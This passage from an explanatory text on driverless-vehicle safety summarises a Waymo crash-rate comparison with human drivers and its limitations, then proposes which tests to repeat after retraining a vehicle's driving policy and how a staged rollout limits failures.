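Waymo's vehicles have driven far enough without anyone at the wheel to allow statistical comparisons of injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving up to January 2025 in four US cities and compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes and for the streets Waymo's vehicles use most.

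Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than in the human benchmark. The 95% interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Among collisions between vehicles at intersections, those with any reported injury were 96% less frequent.

This is much stronger evidence than any track result, and a reduction of that size is hard to explain by flaws in the benchmark alone. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate. The distance driven is about a fifth of the 275 million miles needed to support a claim about deaths, even if none occurred. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it can't support a claim about freeways, and it pools many software versions.

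It measures the whole service, including the remote staff, but it counts only crashes, so it would not include the delayed ambulance in San Francisco. It also does not apply to Nuro or Tesla, whose vehicles have different sensors, software and operating limits.

### What to retest after retraining

Nuro (2025) checks new behaviours and model improvements on its closed course before trying them on public roads, and rebuilds the course to match problems that its vehicles have met. It gives no list of tests or pass criteria. For the example vehicle without a safety driver, the list might be:

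| Part | What new weights can change | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It may have lost an old skill | All staged hazards, including those it passed before |
| Runtime monitor | Its scores may shift | Calibration, then staged failures |
| Filter and backup controller | They may have to act more often | Interventions per 100 km |
| Remote assistance | The policy may ask for help more often | Requests per vehicle-hour, then the staffing calculation |
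| Emergency stop | Nothing, if it bypasses the policy | Routine checks only |

Safety drivers should return for the first trips with new weights, at least until the request rate and the filter's interventions have settled. The team can then release the update to a few empty vehicles. Suppose a bad update causes one failure every 1,000 km, each vehicle drives 200 km a day, and staff need a day to recognise a failure and withdraw the update. During that day, an average of four more failures would occur if all 20 vehicles had the update, compared with 0.4 if only two had it.

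A change that improves one indicator can create a risk that the indicator doesn't measure. Waymo responded to the outage by making its vehicles cross intersections where the signals are out more decisively, with fewer requests for confirmation. That should keep more of them moving, but it removes a human check from some crossings. A team making the same change should repeat its track tests with dark signals, including a cyclist who doesn't stop and an officer directing traffic.
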